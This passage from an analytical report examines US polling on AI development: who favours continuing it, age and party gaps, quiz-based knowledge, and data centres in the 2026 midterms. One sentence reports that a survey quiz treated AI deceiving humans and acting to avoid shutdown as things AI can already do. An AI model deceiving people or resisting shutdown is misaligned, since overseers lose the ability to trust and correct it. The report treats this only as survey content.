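| Politics | Close to average | Close to average | 45% Republican |
| Use of AI | 30% have never used it | Close to average | 40% use it daily |

The 16 per cent who would carry on with superhuman AI were similar: 66 per cent were men, 39 per cent were under 35 and 47 per cent were Republicans.

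These figures show who makes up each group, not how likely a person is to be in it. Assuming men are 49 per cent of adults, about 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women would continue developing expert-level AI. About half of men wanted proof of safety or no development, so most of the disagreement is among men rather than between men and women.

The group also does not closely fit the stereotype of the Silicon Valley enthusiast. Only 20 per cent of its members worked in technology, though that was higher than the share in the general population. Compared with the whole sample, more of the group had degrees and lived in big cities, and slightly more were Black, while white respondents made up more of the cautious majority.

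Many people in the ambiguous group on superhuman AI may see good arguments on both sides rather than have no opinion. In that group, 66 per cent used AI at least monthly, and 54 per cent claimed a working or advanced knowledge of it. The group leaned Democratic and wanted national regulators to decide how such systems are developed.

Some respondents probably answered carelessly. Of those who wanted proof of safety or a ban for superhuman AI, 18 per cent had given ambiguous answers about expert-level AI or been willing to carry on with it. About 12 per cent of the sample therefore became more cautious when asked about superhuman AI, but the share wanting proof or a ban rose by only 7 percentage points. This means at least 4 per cent of the sample wanted proof or a ban for expert-level AI but not for superhuman AI, and it is hard to see why anyone would demand more proof for the weaker technology.

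All these profiles rest on small numbers of people. Seventeen per cent of 2,000 respondents is 340, and for a share near 50 per cent the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25/340) = 0.053, or about 5 points before weighting.

With a design effect of 1.25, the margin of error would be about 6 points. A group that is 64 per cent male in the sample is almost certainly mostly men, but one that is 45 per cent Republican could really be 40 or 50 per cent Republican, so its political leaning is uncertain. The margin grows quickly as groups get smaller. Pew Research Center's *Midterm election preferences of the 2026 typology groups* (2026) gives a margin of 10.1 points for one group of 144 voters, where the simple formula would give 8.2.

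### Older people want to lead, younger people mind speed less

In its June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 56 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The share was 51 per cent among those aged 50 to 64, 37 per cent among those aged 30 to 49, and 26 per cent among those under 30. A larger share of the under-30s, 36 per cent, said it was not too important or not at all important.

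Young Americans are more likely to be Democrats, which can explain only part of the age gap. On the same question, the oldest and youngest adults differed by 30 points, and Democrats and Republicans by 20. Even if every young adult were a Democrat and every pensioner a Republican, party alone would account for only 20 of those 30 points.

The age pattern reverses on the question of speed. Older people made up a larger share of those who wanted proof of safety first in the Future of Life Institute's survey. In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a Republican group, the youngest voters were much keener on speed than the oldest, at least before the pollster mentioned China. The sponsors wanted nearly opposite things, so the agreement between their results is more convincing.

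A likely explanation is that older people think of AI as a contest between countries, while younger people think of it as a technology they use. This would also explain why the 2024 poll's questions about China swayed older voters much more than the youngest, but none of the surveys tested this explanation.

Most young people are still cautious. Roughly a fifth of adults under 35 would continue developing expert-level AI, assuming that age group makes up about 29 per cent of the population.

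Men and graduates are more inclined than women and non-graduates to favour both leadership in AI and its continued development. Young people do not show this pattern. In Pew's survey, 50 per cent of men called leadership highly important, compared with 36 per cent of women. The figures were 50 per cent for people with a bachelor's degree and 39 per cent for those without one.

### Knowing about AI and claiming to know

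People who score higher on a quiz about AI are more cautious about it, while people who rate their own knowledge of AI more highly are less cautious. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on whether AI can already do each of 16 things. The table shows their views on superhuman AI by quiz score.

| Correct answers | Share of adults | Proof of safety first, or never | Ambiguous | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
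| 12 to 16 | 24% | 72% | 13% | 13% |
| 8 to 11 | 61% | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| 0 to 7 | 15% | 49% | 20% | 23% |

The pattern is weaker for expert-level AI, where 18 per cent of high scorers and 21 per cent of low scorers would carry on. The firm reports that 71 per cent of high scorers were cautious about expert-level AI, but its three shares for that group add up to 109 per cent. The results for the whole sample imply that the correct figure is about 62 per cent.

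People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge made up a third of those who would carry on with expert-level AI, a larger share than in the sample as a whole. Of everyone who claimed that level of knowledge, 25 per cent thought that technical obstacles or the government would prevent expert-level AI. This was close to the figure for low scorers (26 per cent) and well above that for high scorers (8 per cent).

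The quiz asked whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer to both was yes. Anyone who had read alarming news about AI would score higher, and the same news would probably make them more worried. The scores therefore don't establish that people who understand AI are more afraid of it than people who only think they understand it.

The low scorers were also younger, and 78 per cent of them had no degree, compared with 47 per cent of the high scorers. Age or education could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of knowledge. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to call extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79 to 48 per cent), but also more likely to call competition with other countries a good reason to develop it (65 to 53 per cent).

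People who scored high or low on knowledge of AI used it about as much as everyone else, although more of the low scorers had never tried it. Vigers and Lall report that 46 per cent of AI users trusted it at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31 per cent of all adults. Trust may lead people to use AI more, or they may come to trust it by using it.

### Where the parties agree

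Majorities of both parties want safety rules, and majorities of both think AI is developing too quickly. The table lists the clearest comparisons. The figures on pace, reported by Labow, come from the September 2026 AP-NORC poll. The figures on a pause, reported by The Blaze, come from Politico's poll that month, which compares people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump. The last column divides the odds for the party with the higher share by the odds for the other party. The odds are the share who gave the answer divided by the share who didn't.

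| Answer | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Difference in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety and data security rules, even if development is slower (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% | 9 | 1.9 |
| Pause AI development (The Blaze) | 58% | 44% | 14 | 1.8 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% | 20 | 2.3 |
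| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Develop AI with a broad coalition of allies (Vigers and Lall) | 58% | 30% | 28 | 3.2 |

The percentages make the parties look a little closer on rules than they are, because when more than eight in ten people give the same answer, the parties have less room to differ. Comparing odds instead partly corrects for this, and the parties are still closer on rules than on leadership, pace or allies. They are about as close on a pause as they are on rules.

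Democrats and Republicans differ more on questions about rivalry with other countries. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each party gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but the parties differed on how much priority to give competing with other countries. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found a similar divide over cooperation with China in general.

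On leadership in AI, Democrats and Republicans disagree mostly about how much it matters. In Pew Research Center's survey, 69 per cent of Democrats and 86 per cent of Republicans thought it at least somewhat important. The parties are not always divided over international limits either. In the University of Maryland's survey, Democrats and Republicans were about equally supportive of the treaty on autonomous weapons.

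Fear of AI is also common in both parties. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of Trump's voters and the same share of Harris's said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 61 per cent of Trump's voters and 72 per cent of Harris's. This fear seems more likely to lead Harris's voters than Trump's to want a pause, perhaps because fewer of them worry about who else might keep developing AI.

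Some of the difference between the parties may be a response to the president. Trump describes AI as a race for global dominance, so Republicans have heard that argument from a politician they support and Democrats from one they oppose. If so, the gap could shrink or reverse under another president. Joe Biden also wanted to keep advanced AI away from China, so wanting to stay ahead isn't naturally a Republican position.

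Neither party has won much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent thought neither could do a good job. Thirty-one per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

### Did AI move votes in 2026?

A widely held opinion may have little political effect if people don't vote on it. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that, before the November 2026 midterm elections, 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 per cent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues by this measure.

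AI mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates (54 per cent) than to supporters of Republicans (34 per cent). But Democrats rated most issues higher that year, by an average of about 13 points across the 16, so perhaps a third of the 20-point gap is specific to AI. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that "AI and data centers" also ranked near the bottom of a shorter Gallup list in October, tenth of 11 issues and ahead of only climate change.

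How much AI seemed to matter depended heavily on whether voters could choose more than one issue. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters to name the single biggest issue facing the country. After the election, the polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). NBC's exit poll instead asked whether AI had been a factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

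| Poll in 2026 | What voters judged | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | The biggest issue facing the country | 1% |
| Cato Institute (New York Times/Siena), October | The most important issue in voting for Congress | under 1% |
| Mills (Cygnal), after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, published in October | Whether AI was very important to their vote | 44% |
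| Nazzaro and Frazin (NBC exit poll), November | Whether data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

These results are compatible. A voter who cares most about prices but also dislikes the data centre planned near her home would count towards the 56 per cent but not the 1 per cent. NBC's 56 per cent includes 23 per cent who called the subject "crucial", which is probably closer to the share for whom it mattered a good deal.

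NBC's item is also only partly about AI. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as covering "AI and data centers". Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many of their opponents blame them for higher bills, so a respondent could call the subject crucial because of her bill and have no view about superintelligence.

The election results seem to show a stronger effect. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the Democrats won control of Congress, that opposition to data centres helped shape important races, and that pro-AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, struggled to turn their money into victories. Democrats who had campaigned partly for a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

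The exit polls can't show how many votes opposition to data centres changed. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But about three-quarters of all voters opposed one, so in a year when Democrats did well, most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had affected nobody's vote. Most Republicans were also opposed, and they still mainly voted for Republican candidates.

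There is better evidence that opponents of data centres feel more strongly than supporters. When Pew Research Center asked voters about political leaders who support building data centres nearby, 43 per cent disliked this a lot and 3 per cent liked it a lot. Republican voters were less hostile than Democratic voters, but those who disliked it still outnumbered those who liked it by about three to one, and 42 per cent didn't mind either way.

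Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres directly, without choosing a party. The side that wanted restrictions won 40 of 41, according to Mills. These measures were not a national vote on AI, since 21 of them were in Ohio and they ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules. They also show little about whether people want a race, because a voter can want the United States to beat China and still want data centres built elsewhere.
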